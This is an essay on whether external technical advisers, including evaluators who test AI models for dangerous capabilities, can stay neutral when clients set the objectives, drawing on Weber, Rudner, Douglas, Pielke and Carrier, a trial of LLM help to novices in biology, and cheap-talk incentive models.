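# Can external technical advisers stay neutral when governments set the objectives?

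## The rule that leaders choose ends and advisers choose means

An external technical adviser is a person or body that an organisation, the client, engages for technical knowledge but gives no formal power to decide. The client says what the advice is for. Hydrologists advise ministries on flood defences this way, epidemiologists advise them on vaccines, and machine learning specialists now advise governments and AI companies on whether a model is safe. The arrangement is usually defended by the rule that leaders choose the ends and advisers work out the means. If advisers can keep to this rule, their own opinions about what the government ought to want shouldn't matter much. Philosophers of science have long asked whether they can. A harder version of the question is whether an adviser can stay neutral when the job is to write the test of whether the client has reached its goal.

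More and more people work as external technical advisers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of six AI companies signed a White House document in late September 2026 and promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Evaluators test AI models or review developers' safety claims. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators that would work inside the company. OpenAI comes close to stating the rule on its page about external testing, where it says that it scopes the work and outside teams "apply their own methods". Governments have sometimes divided the work less clearly. When the US AI Safety Institute picked Scale AI as its first outside evaluator in February 2025, the two planned to write the testing criteria together, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps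 Scale AI for model evaluation*.

The client still decides what to do with the result, but if it releases a model because the model passed, whoever set the pass mark had some part in that decision.

### The rule and the reason for it

In *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, the philosopher Joe Roussos (2023) builds the rule from two older ideas. The first is the value-free ideal that scientists should gather evidence and accept hypotheses without relying on values such as justice or welfare, though they may use values that help in finding the truth, such as simplicity. The second is a division of labour, which Roussos illustrates with a line credited, perhaps wrongly, to Margaret Thatcher: "advisors advise, ministers decide." Together they form his "neutral advisor ideal", called the neutral adviser rule here, under which advisers supply only value-free information and leave the ends to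 others.

A minister who personally signs every decision satisfies only half of this rule if the report behind a decision favours what the adviser who wrote it cares about. The democratic case for the rule is mostly an objection to that kind of advice. On Roussos's account, a policy is democratically right when it reflects the values of the people the policymaker represents. Advisers are unelected, and there is little reason to expect their values to match the public's. If their values influence the advice, they will influence the policy as well.

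In a modern state, officials in a regulatory agency draw authority from two sources, according to Hicks (2023) in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*. Voters elect politicians who delegate to the agency, and experts rise within it on credentials and competence. These sources of authority could easily conflict, and the rule is meant to prevent that by keeping controversial questions out of the experts' work. American regulators built this division into their procedures by separating risk assessment (how likely is the harm, and how large?) from risk management (what should we do about it?). Hicks thinks the rule fails to keep controversy out, because a party with money can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make a respectable technical case for the policy it prefers.

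Many scientists sincerely accept the rule. Zeynep Pamuk's *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) cites interviews with hundreds of scientists who had worked on official assessments of acid rain, ozone loss and sea-level rise. Most thought they could inform policy reliably and stay neutral, and some gave the democratic reason that political judgements were neither their right nor their responsibility. Pamuk defines neutrality as a stance of restraint, a version of the rule that its critics should take seriously. Advisers leave moral and political judgements aside while advising, which they can do more or less well, even if they have opinions and science is not value-free.

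### Neutral, independent, honest, accurate

People who call an adviser "not objective" may mean that the adviser lacks neutrality, independence, honesty or accuracy. Neutral advisers don't let their own view of which ends are good affect the advice. Independent advisers are free from the client's power over pay, access, scope and publication. Honest advisers say what they believe and leave out nothing that would change the reader's mind. Accurate advisers get the facts right.

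Suppose a ministry wants to protect a village from floods, and one option is to let the river spill over farmland upstream (a case adapted from Roussos).

Neutrality is different from independence, honesty and accuracy. A university hydrologist whom the ministry can neither pay nor silence may be independent and honest, and her figures may be right, but she isn't neutral if she counts the houses saved and never considers the crops and livestock. A consultant who needs the ministry's next contract isn't independent, but he is neutral if he sets out houses and farmland side by side and favours neither. A third adviser who says on page one that farms should come first, and argues for it, is honest but not neutral. A fourth could be neutral, independent and honest but still give unreliable advice because the rainfall records used are thirty years out of date.

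A contract can protect an adviser's independence, but a lack of neutrality needs a different remedy. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask the evaluator Apollo Research to redact confidential information, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Those terms protect Apollo's independence, but they don't affect whether its own sense of which dangers matter most shapes what it looks for. Much of the public argument about AI evaluators concerns independence, but even a fully independent evaluator might not be neutral.

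Outsiders can often check accuracy without knowing anyone's motives. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, describes a study by Gilles-Eric Séralini, a campaigner against genetically modified crops, who reported more cancer in rats fed modified maize. Carrier suspects that politics shaped the study's design, but critics didn't need to prove that to point out that the groups of rats were too small and that the strain was likely to develop cancer anyway.

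### Who fills in the decision table

Roussos uses a standard tool of decision theory to show what the rule divides up. A decision table has a row for each option and a column for each state of the world, meaning each way that things outside the decision might turn out. In each cell stands the consequence of taking that option in that state. The decision-maker then needs a probability for every state and a value (a "utility") for every consequence. In the orthodox theory the value of an option is the sum, over all states, of probability times utility:

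V(option i) = Σⱼ Pr(state j) × U(consequence of option i in state j)

His example is the replacement of London's flood barrier as the sea rises.

| Part of the table | In the barrier example | Who fills it in under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| States | The sea rises by less than 30 cm, by 30–70 cm, or by more | Adviser |
| Probabilities | How likely each rise is | Adviser |
| Options | Keep the old barrier, build one good for 70 cm, build a taller one | Leader on a narrow reading, adviser on a wide one |
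| Consequences | Which barrier holds, what floods, what money goes to waste | Leader on a narrow reading, adviser on a wide one |
| Values | How bad a flood is, set against the cost | Leader |

The narrow reading, which Roussos thinks philosophers have too often assumed, lets advisers supply only the states and their probabilities. The wide reading takes "work out the means" literally and also lets them propose options and predict results. On both readings the leader supplies the values, and these can determine which option is best. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the 70 cm barrier costs 2 billion pounds, the taller one costs 5 billion, and the chance of a rise above 70 cm is 10%. If the leader counts a catastrophic flood as a loss of L billion, the cheaper barrier has an expected cost of 2 + 0.1 × L billion, so it is the better choice only when L is below 30. Engineers can supply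 the costs and the probability, but under the rule the leader must set L.

The rule is hard to apply because people have to work out the table's rows and columns themselves. Roussos describes them doing this in rounds. They use rough states to think of options, use the options to see which states need splitting, and start again after looking at the consequences. Scientists take part in every round. If water engineers present the flood problem as one of harm to the village, the table may leave out the drowned farmland, and a minister then can't put a value on that loss. Somebody also has to choose the threshold for calling a barrier "safe", which in Roussos's example means that it holds against a hundred-year flood, one with a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year.

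### From a sentence to a pass mark

Picking the 1% is an example of specification, which means turning a stated objective into a quantity, a test, a scoring rule and a threshold. For AI models, this is most of the work. Suppose a minister says that no model may give serious help to someone making a weapon. Parliament could vote on that sentence, but nobody could test a model against it until someone had settled at least five things.

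1. Whose help counts. A model that is useless to a state laboratory might carry a chemistry graduate a long way.
2. The comparison. "Help" could mean more than a person gets from nothing, from a search engine, or from the models that anyone can already download.
3. The test. A written quiz is quick and cheap; a supervised laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in is closer to the worry, and slow.
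4. The score. The adviser might count the volunteers who finish, the hours they save, or the single best performance.
5. The threshold, the score at which the minister will act.

Suppose the adviser runs a laboratory trial with graduates, comparing those who have only a search engine with those who also have the model, and measures the share who finish. In the first group 12 of 100 finish, and in the second 18 of 100 do. That is a rise of six percentage points, or 50%, so the model passes if the threshold is a rise of ten percentage points but fails if it is a rise of 50%. If the comparison group instead has an older, freely available model and 17 of them finish, the new model adds only one percentage point and passes under both thresholds.

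The six-point rise is also uncertain. With groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +16 points. A regulator who blocks a model only on proof of harm would allow this one, while a regulator who requires proof that the rise is under ten points would block it. Philosophers discuss this choice between two kinds of error, which do different harm, under the name of inductive risk. The minister's sentence has stayed the same throughout, and every choice would look normal in a technical annex.

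Carrier reports that in 2001 the German Radiation Protection Commission, which was looking into the hazards of mobile phones, declined to recommend a lower radiation limit as a precaution. Its members argued that proposing a specific precautionary limit would mean deciding how much protection people should have, which is a political decision. This is hard to fault as an application of the rule, but Carrier complains that it left the government with little it could use. Pamuk argues more generally that there is a standing conflict between neutrality and usefulness.

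*The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a 2011 review by the political scientist Roger Pielke in Issues in Science and Technology, suggests a way to ease the conflict. It argues that science can't determine the acceptable level of a risk, so policymakers should ask scientists what is known about a pollutant's effects at various concentrations, rather than whether it is a threat, and then set the limit themselves. This seems right for thresholds. It helps less with the earlier steps, because the adviser has to choose the volunteers and the comparison before there are any results to report. An adviser could run the trial several ways and report each result conditionally ("if you are worried about graduates, then..."), provided that the client will pay for several trials.

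### Pielke's four roles

Pielke is better known for sorting advisers into four roles, which Roussos describes using Pielke's example of a person choosing a restaurant. The *pure scientist* offers only research on nutrition. The *science arbiter* answers factual questions, such as where to find the nearest vegan place. The *issue advocate* tries to get the diner to eat Thai. The *honest broker of policy alternatives* lists all the relevant restaurants, with information to help the diner choose. In his newsletter series *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke adds the stealth issue advocate, who pushes one outcome while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. He regards the four open roles as legitimate and advises only against stealth. He also thinks arbitration and honest brokering are best left to committees, since any one person has blind spots.

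"Objectivity is more possible", Pielke wrote in a passage that Roussos quotes, where the decision is "highly specified or constrained" and the decision-maker has a clear technical question. Ingold (2018), who studies political coalitions, similarly argues that experts only provide information where one coalition dominates and there is little conflict, though she offers a typology, not a count of cases. An evaluator who receives a finished test, comparison and threshold is close to Pielke's arbiter and has a fair chance of staying neutral. An evaluator who receives only the minister's stated objective has to choose the test, comparison and threshold, which Pielke's claim assumes are already settled.

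That evaluator could instead act as an honest broker to some extent, by offering the minister several tests to choose from. But Roussos notes that there are always too many options to list, so someone has to judge which are feasible, and those judgements can reflect values that the expert doesn't notice.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Philosophers can identify where an adviser has to make a value judgement, but not how often real advisers exploit those points. Economists can model an adviser with preferences of his own and work out when he would gain by slanting a report, given assumptions about what he wants and what the client can check. Experimenters can give experts the same file and randomly assign them to one side or the other, so that a difference in findings can be attributed to which side hired them, but the cases are simplified and the stakes are lower. Surveys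 of commissioned researchers cover real contracts, but only through what people remember and will admit. Akerlof, Allegra and colleagues (2022), in *Global perspectives on scientists' roles in legislative policymaking*, found little empirical research on how experts see their own roles.

Historians with access to the minutes can trace a piece of advice from the stated objective to the decision, but they can't see what would have happened with a different adviser. The evidence on AI evaluators is largely agreements, disclosures and published reports, most of them recent and many written by the parties themselves. Statutes show where legislators meant to draw the line between ends and methods, but finding out where it ended up requires reading the standards that the outside bodies then wrote.

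## Philosophical arguments over whether means can be separated from ends

Writers who separate ends from means usually cite *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*, an essay the German sociologist Max Weber wrote early in the twentieth century, when he and his colleagues took over a social science journal. The journal criticised government policy and also claimed to be purely scientific, and Weber tried to explain how it could do both.

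Weber allowed scientists to say a good deal about ends. They can work out which means would reach a goal and how likely each is to succeed. If no available means would reach it, they can say so, which is itself a criticism of the goal. They can predict side effects, so that whoever is choosing knows how pursuing the goal would harm other things that matter. They can also check whether a person's goals are consistent. Carrier gives the recent example of climate scientists, who can point out that nobody can both meet the temperature goals of the 2015 Paris accord and keep up a way of life that burns a lot of fossil fuel.

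Weber wrote that an empirical science "cannot tell anyone what he should do". He thought the person who acts must decide whether to hold a goal. He didn't think compromise avoided this choice, because a middle course between two parties is no more scientific than either extreme.

Hammersley (2017) argues that Weber's position is mostly sound and that the usual reasons for rejecting it rest on misconceptions. Most of the arguments below don't refute Weber's position, because his central claim is only that facts don't settle which ends to hold. The neutral adviser rule also assumes that advisers can report the facts without relying on any view about ends.

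### How sure an adviser has to be

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that means can't be separated from ends. He thought the popular arguments for this conclusion were too weak. They point out that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices, but a defender of value-free science can reply that the choice comes before the science and that a good scientist keeps prejudice out of it. Rudner wanted a value judgement that even a perfect scientist would have to make, and he argued that deciding how much proof is enough requires one.

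1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, then, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary moral sense of bad.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

In Rudner's examples, a chemist who says that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs to be surer than an inspector who says that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Researchers make the same kind of choice whenever they pick a significance level. At the customary 5%, they accept a one-in-twenty chance of seeing an effect when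 there is none, and Rudner quotes an admission in a statistics textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about the figure.

Rudner offered no formula for the standard of proof. One follows from the criterion that Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used in his reply, which is to choose the act with the best expected result. Let p be the probability that an AI model is dangerous. An adviser can warn or stay silent. Warning about a safe model costs C(false alarm), staying silent about a dangerous one costs C(miss), and being right costs nothing. The expected cost of warning is then (1 − p) × C(false alarm), and the expected cost of silence is p × C(miss). Warning is the better choice when

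p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm for one client, the adviser should warn that client when the chance of danger is above 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad for another client, the threshold falls to 1%. An adviser who thinks there is a 5% chance of danger should therefore warn the second client but not the first, even though both are asking about the same model and the evidence is the same.

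### One trial and several pieces of advice

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether large language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could search the internet but not use language models, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

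Of the 77 people with language models, 4 finished the three core tasks (5.2%), which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is consistent with anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling. The team then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis it hadn't planned before the trial, to get a more sensitive estimate. On a typical task, people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimated probability that language models helped at all was 85.5%.

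Suppose a minister asks whether these results call for a public warning. To answer, the adviser has to know what the minister counts as dangerous and how the minister weighs a false alarm against a missed danger. The paper gives the probability of any improvement. A 95% interval normally leaves 2.5% above its upper end, so the chance of a more than 2.62-fold improvement is about 2.5%. The chance of at least a doubling is roughly 13%, assuming the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.

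| What counts as dangerous | Probability | False alarm 9 times as bad (threshold 0.90) | Equally bad (0.50) | Miss 9 times as bad (0.10) | Miss 99 times as bad (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any improvement | 85.5% | Silent | Warn | Warn | Warn |
| At least a doubling | about 13% | Silent | Silent | Warn | Warn |
| More than 2.62 times | about 2.5% | Silent | Silent | Silent | Warn |

Every cell uses the same data. Hong and colleagues write that their interval is "likely ruling out" improvements above 2.62 times. That wording is normal in a results section, but it already includes a standard of proof in Rudner's sense. A minister who thinks a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm shouldn't treat a 2.5% chance as ruled out.

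The figures only illustrate how the reasoning works. The trial used language models from mid-2025, so a minister can't learn much from it about newer ones. The ratio also doesn't measure how many beginners would try such a thing, or how much harm a successful one would do.

### Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to the client

Jeffrey agreed that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgements, but he denied that accepting them is a scientist's job. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that had passed a safety test, so that it was very probably free of live virus. Whether that probability is high enough to accept that the batch is safe depends on who will get the vaccine. It might be high enough for pet monkeys but too low for children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who the recipients are. The problem is worse for a general scientific law, because people will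 rely on it in many kinds of decisions, and no single standard of proof could suit them all when the seriousness of a mistake varies. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report probabilities and let the people who act weigh the consequences of error for themselves, though he didn't claim that this was a fully satisfactory account of science.

On this view an adviser would hand the minister the second column of the table and let the minister find the right cell. That seems to me to be a good answer to Rudner's original argument. -- 

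It also suits the evaluation of AI models, where a developer, an insurer and a health ministry may all read the same result but have different things to lose.

Rudner anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 85.5%, a scientist must first accept the hypothesis that it is 85.5%, and accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Heather Douglas repeats the point in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, as does Matthew Brown in *For Values in Science*, a survey that sides with the critics of value-free science. But someone can be 85% confident of rain without accepting any theory about her own confidence. Errors in the probability itself also tend to have smaller practical consequences. If the true figure for "any improvement" were 80%, no cell in that row of the table would change. Error matters more for the doubling estimate, where a fall from 13% to 9% would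 remove one of the warnings. Brown grants that these second-order errors may matter less and less, but thinks nobody can know this before looking at the case.

Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that Rudner's critics were right about his argument, but offers a new argument for his conclusion as it applies to people who advise governments. She relies on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results, and on the difference between private and public decisions. Suppose an adviser thinks the chance of danger is between 5% and 30%, and the ministry's form has one box for "low" (under 10%) and another for "medium" (10% to 50%). The adviser has to tick one box even though her private belief fits neither, and it is hard to see how she could choose without asking which wrong tick would do more harm. The ministry could redesign the form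 to allow ranges, but no form can record everything an adviser believes.

Sometimes an adviser has no probability to report. Jeffrey noted that the most influential statisticians of his day thought researchers often lack reasonable grounds for assigning one. These statisticians had rules that don't require probabilities, such as minimax, which picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism. An adviser who applies it for a client has therefore decided how cautious the client will be.

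### Judgements that come before the result

Douglas's stronger objection is that values enter long before anyone has a probability to report. In a 1978 study, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin, kept a fourth group as a control, and examined slides of the rats' livers after two years. Over the next fourteen years, three other teams re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A pathologist who calls too many borderline slides cancerous overstates dioxin's danger and may prompt needless regulation, while one who calls too many healthy understates it and may contribute to rules that are too weak. Douglas reports that Maine weakened its water-quality standards after an industry-sponsored review of the slides in the 1990s.

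The probability that dioxin causes cancer, as reported to a minister, already depends on pathologists' judgments about individual slides. In principle, the pathologists could attach an uncertainty to each judgment and carry it through to the final probability. Douglas answers that scientists often can't estimate that uncertainty. Epidemiologists, for instance, rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows how often the certificates are wrong.

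Hong and colleagues had to choose how to count 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. If the analysis counts them as failures, 68.8% of the people with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the p-value is 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the analysis excludes them, the rates are 79.7% and 62.5%, and the p-value is 0.025, below the threshold. The team published both results so readers can see the difference, but an adviser limited to one page might report only one.

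Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, think publishing both is the right habit. They define a "bifurcation point" as a place where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence, and they want scientists to remove as many of these as they can. They suggest that the pathologists in the dioxin case could probably have agreed on a plainer description of the slides and argued only about what to infer from it. They are willing to grant that science can't be free of values, and even that a value-free science would be undesirable. But they still think scientists should act as if science should be value-free, because trying does some good even if nobody succeeds.

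Douglas's argument defeats the strict version of the rule, under which advisers supply only value-free information. No client could make all of these judgment calls for the adviser, and most clients would never hear of them. But this doesn't mean advisers have to use their own values. A pathologist could ask which error the client considers worse and read the borderline slides accordingly. Her report wouldn't be value-free, but she would be neutral in the sense of keeping her own view of the ends out of it.

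Douglas would probably not be content with that, because her case rests on responsibility. We blame drivers for recklessness even when they mean no harm, and she sees no reason to excuse scientists from thinking about the harm their errors could do. We might excuse them if we valued truth above everything else, but the limits on experiments with human subjects suggest that we don't. We might also excuse them if somebody else did the moral thinking, but she believes the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. If a client cares less about a miss than an adviser thinks any decent person would, the adviser can apply the client's view of how bad each error is and say in the report whose view it is, or she can refuse the work. If she quietly substitutes her own view, she misleads a client who thinks the report reflects his.

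### Hedged claims and conditional advice

Defenders of value-free advice have two main proposals for dealing with these judgements. Pamuk's *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* describes one from the philosopher Gregor Betz, who wants scientists to weaken their claims until the evidence supports them beyond reasonable doubt. The risk of error is then so small that nobody needs to weigh one kind of error against the other.

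In the biology trial, such hedging might produce the claim that language models multiplied the beginners' success on a typical task by between 0.5 and 4. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, that is almost certainly true, but it doesn't help the minister decide whether to warn anyone, because the models may have done anything from halving the success rate to quadrupling it. Brown describes this as a trade-off between certainty and information. He argues that how far to hedge depends on what the client needs the claim for, which is itself a question about values. Carrier agrees with Betz about value-free advice but also doubts that hedging would work. He can't see how anyone would use near-certainties alone to choose between cutting emissions, adapting to a warmer climate and engineering the climate.

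Carrier proposes conditional advice, in which an adviser states the goal as a separate premise and so can presuppose it without promoting it. For example, an adviser might say, "If you would rather overestimate side effects than underestimate them, then do this." A government can also commission advice on how to reach a goal it has chosen, in which case the value comes from the government. Carrier wants advisers to prepare several policy packages, each built around different goals. In an epidemic, one package might put public health first, another the economy and a third individual liberty. He expects people to trust the advice more if one of the packages reflects their own views, though he gives no data on this.

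Carrier recognises that the judgements Douglas describes are too numerous and technical to put to a minister one at a time. Ten yes-or-no choices would produce 1,024 versions of a report. He suggests that advisers instead state the general principle behind their choices, such as the precautionary principle, which allows action against a likely risk before anyone has proved it, or the rival principle of "sound science", which requires positive evidence of a risk first. Two or three versions of the report might then be enough, or even fewer if the adviser first checked which choices change the conclusion, which is roughly what Menon and Stegenga recommend. The AI evaluator METR has done something like this by publishing three scores for one model.

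A more serious weakness of conditional advice is that advisers can only state the premises they notice. Carrier himself gives the example of medical researchers who, between about 1970 and 2000, commonly treated the menopause as an illness caused by a lack of oestrogen, because they connected femininity with fertility, and judged treatments by whether these preserved it. Few would have thought to begin a paper with "if you regard the menopause as a disease". People with a different view of women's lives had to point out the assumption. Carrier concludes that values will always influence scientific knowledge to some extent, but he thinks advice can still stay close to the ideal.

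Carrier's two routes also diverge in practice. A commissioned adviser takes the client's goal as given, while one who offers several packages presents goals the client may not like. Carrier admits that commissioned advice is hard to reconcile with independence in this sense. A company that hires an evaluator to check a model against the company's own threshold has commissioned the first kind of advice and may not want to pay for the second.

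Conditional advice therefore preserves part of the rule. It works for disagreements people already know about, such as how cautious to be, but fails for assumptions that everyone involved shares.

### Ends that change once people see the means

Rudner and Douglas looked for values in the adviser's work. The American philosopher John Dewey doubted that leaders could settle their objectives before advisers started work. He argued that people start with a rough idea of what they want and revise it as they learn what achieving it would require and what else would result. A ministry may begin by wanting a village to stay dry in every flood. When it learns that this means flooding the farms upstream, it may decide that it really wanted nobody to die and the houses to be habitable again within a month. Charles Hitch, an economist who worked on American nuclear forces, held a similar view of military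 objectives.

Weber said that one of the most important jobs of technical criticism is to show people what they will have to give up to achieve their goals, which would be pointless if they couldn't change those goals. He also warned that nobody can resolve a question of social policy on technical grounds alone, because people still disagree about the ends.

Research on civil servants suggests that governments seldom finish choosing their ends before they hand over the work. Hannah Hilligardt's *Science as Public Service* cites the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who found that even front-desk officials have to cope with vague and conflicting goals, and the philosopher Joseph Heath, who shows that senior officials help write the policies they are supposed to carry out.

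Dewey's argument narrows the rule but doesn't defeat it. A leader and an adviser can meet repeatedly, and the leader can change the goal each time. But they can't settle the goal at the start and meet again a year later for the answer. Repeated meetings do give the adviser some influence, since the drawbacks a leader hears about first, or in most detail, are likely to affect what the leader ends up wanting.

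Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch turned this idea into a model for official assessments in 2015. In their "pragmatic enlightened model", as Carrier summarises it, advisers work out alternative policy pathways that differ in their objectives, means and practical consequences. On this view, advisers are like mapmakers who show where each road goes and what lies along it, and governments may change their objectives after seeing the alternatives.

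The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the obvious place to try revising ends in light of means. It assesses climate research for governments and describes its work as "policy-relevant, and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". It could compare a route that cuts emissions quickly with one that relies more on adaptation, and set out who would gain and lose from each. Governments could then reconsider their targets and ask for new routes.

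Critics object that the map already contains value judgements. Much climate advice depends on models that combine climate science with economics. Carrier explains that these models typically add up wealth across the world and look for the largest total, so a given loss counts the same whether it falls on rich or poor people. Using this method is a decision to ignore how wealth is distributed, even though it looks like ordinary economics.

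The models also need a discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. In 2006 and 2007, the economist William Nordhaus used a rate of 6% and found that heavy spending on the climate now wouldn't pay, while Nicholas Stern used 1.4% and found that it would. At 6%, $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now counts as about $3 today (1,000 / 1.06¹⁰⁰), and at 1.4% it counts as about $249 (1,000 / 1.014¹⁰⁰). Nordhaus had taken his rate from the interest rates of the time, which made it look like a fact. Stern replied that the choice of rate needs a moral argument because it decides how generations share a burden.

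Nordhaus later turned the discount rate into a setting that users of his model can change. Carrier takes this as evidence that advisers can bring hidden values into the open. The philosopher Eric Winsberg is less hopeful, because modellers make so many choices over the years that nobody can recover all the values behind them. Carrier objects that Winsberg gives no cases to support this. Brown agrees with Winsberg that the early choices are too many and too complex to leave to the client. The discount rate is an easy case for Carrier, since it is a single number that two economists had already argued about in public. A modeller's decision from decades ago about how to represent clouds would be much harder to turn into a setting.

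A map also depends on what evidence its makers accept. Carrier cites the philosopher Stephen John, who pointed out that the IPCC restricts itself to reliable, peer-reviewed work and so leaves out important data that no reputable journal has published yet. This restriction makes the panel less likely to accept false claims but more likely to miss true ones.

### Neutral advice and useful advice

Pamuk calls the conflict between neutrality and usefulness the paradox of scientific advice. Suppose acid rain has changed the chemistry of a lake. An adviser who calls the change "damage" has judged it to be bad. The adviser could avoid that judgment by listing only the chemical changes, but then most readers wouldn't be able to tell whether the lake is safe, which is what they wanted to know.

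Something similar happens when advisers simplify. A committee that wants to stick to the science may leave out a possibility because the evidence for it is weak. But a small probability can dominate a decision if the outcome is bad enough. Pamuk suggests that some parents who refuse vaccines for their children understand the risk and care enormously about a very rare injury. She regards the refusal as a failure of solidarity, but argues that a committee that drops the rare injury from its summary has left out what these parents care about most, and may lose their trust.

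Advisers who give up restraint also need to know whose values to use. Douglas has suggested using the public's. Pamuk replies that this works where the public already agrees, for example that a false alarm about a toxic pollutant is better than a missed danger. Where people disagree, or the science is too new for them to have a view, the advisers are guessing on behalf of people who never chose them.

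Gabriele Badano, in *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, argues that advisers, like judges and legislators, should reason from a conception of justice that doesn't depend on any one religion or philosophy. Hilligardt thinks the demand for public approval of each judgement is a mistake. Civil servants make value judgements all the time, and in her view these can be legitimate if the institution does the job the public gave it, respects its basic principles and works under proper constraints. If she is right, the democratic argument for the neutral adviser rule is weaker than it looks, since unelected people may legitimately make some value judgements. But she is writing about public institutions and publicly funded research, and explicitly leaves out commercial research, so a private evaluator under contract to an AI company would need some other source of legitimacy.

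Pamuk doubts that any committee can escape the paradox on its own. She proposes that committees publish their assumptions and disagreements so that other scientists, interest groups and citizens can argue about them. This would give people who don't share the committee's values a chance to object, though it wouldn't make the advice neutral.

The paradox would be much milder, she says, if a single adviser served a single decision-maker who could explain her values and attitude to risk, because the adviser could then tailor the advice accordingly. An AI company that hires an evaluator comes fairly close to this, since it can say exactly what it counts as dangerous and how sure it wants to be. If the company considers a needless delay as bad as a missed danger, its threshold is 0.50, and an evaluator who faithfully applies it will not warn about a 13% chance that a model doubles a beginner's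 success. People outside the company, who would bear most of the harm from a missed danger, might have set the threshold at 0.10 and wanted the warning.

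## Incentive models of an adviser who disagrees with the client

An evaluator who knows exactly how an AI company weighs a false alarm against a missed danger may still think the company has the weights wrong. Economists have modeled advisers in this position since the early 1980s. They assume most of what the neutral adviser rule requires, namely that the client has chosen a goal, the adviser knows what it is, and she can only report facts. They then work out what she will report if she knows more than the client and would prefer a somewhat different outcome.

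### Why the adviser stays vague

The standard model comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Take the hydrologist who cares about the village's houses and not about crops. The ministry will let the river spill over some share of the farmland upstream, from 0 to 1. By the ministry's own values there is a best share, θ, but it depends on facts about the river that only she knows. Before she reports, the ministry thinks every value of θ is equally likely. The ministry wants to flood θ, and she wants to flood θ + b, where b measures how far they disagree. Each side's loss is the squared distance from what it wants:

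Ministry's loss = (share flooded − θ)²

Adviser's loss = (share flooded − θ − b)²

Her report costs her nothing, the ministry can't check it, and both sides know b.

Suppose b is 0.1, so she always wants ten percentage points more farmland flooded than the ministry would. If the ministry believed any exact figure she gave, she would add ten points to the truth. The ministry knows this and would subtract ten, so she would add twenty, and so on, until her exact figures carried no information. But she can credibly say whether θ is below or above 0.3. If she says "below", the ministry floods 0.15, the middle of that range, and if she says "above", it floods 0.65. When θ is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4 and likes both outcomes equally, because each is 0.25 away. At any lower θ she prefers 0.15 and at any higher one she prefers 0.65, so she has no reason to lie.

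A cut at 0.5 would fail. The ministry would flood 0.25 or 0.75, and if θ were 0.45 she would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so she would falsely say "above". For a cut c to work, c + b has to lie halfway between c/2 and (1 + c)/2, which gives

c = 1/2 − 2b.

When b reaches 0.25, c falls to zero. There is no "below" range left, and nothing she says can affect the decision.

The adviser can be more precise when the disagreement is smaller. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) works through the case where b is 1/40, in which she can credibly name one of four ranges. The table shows the ministry's typical error (the square root of its average loss, in percentage points) when she advises and when she decides herself.

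| Extra farmland she wants flooded | What she can credibly say | Error if she advises | Error if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | Which of four ranges, with cuts at 10%, 30% and 60% | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 points | Below or above 30% | 17.6 | 9.7 |
| 25 points | Nothing | 28.9 | 22.8 |
| 40 points | Nothing | 28.9 | 34.3 |

These are the equilibria in which advice works best. The model always has another in which the ministry ignores the adviser, and she has no reason to give one piece of advice rather than another.

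The hydrologist's report follows the neutral adviser rule, because "more than 30% of the farmland" is a true factual claim and recommends nothing. But if θ is 37%, the ministry will flood 65%, when an adviser who shared its goal would have told it 37%. So confining advisers to facts doesn't remove the effect of their preferences. The ministry allows for the hydrologist's preference and floods the right amount on average, but it floods too little when θ is 29% and far too much when θ is 31%. These errors hurt the hydrologist too, and she would commit to reporting the exact figure if anyone could enforce the promise.

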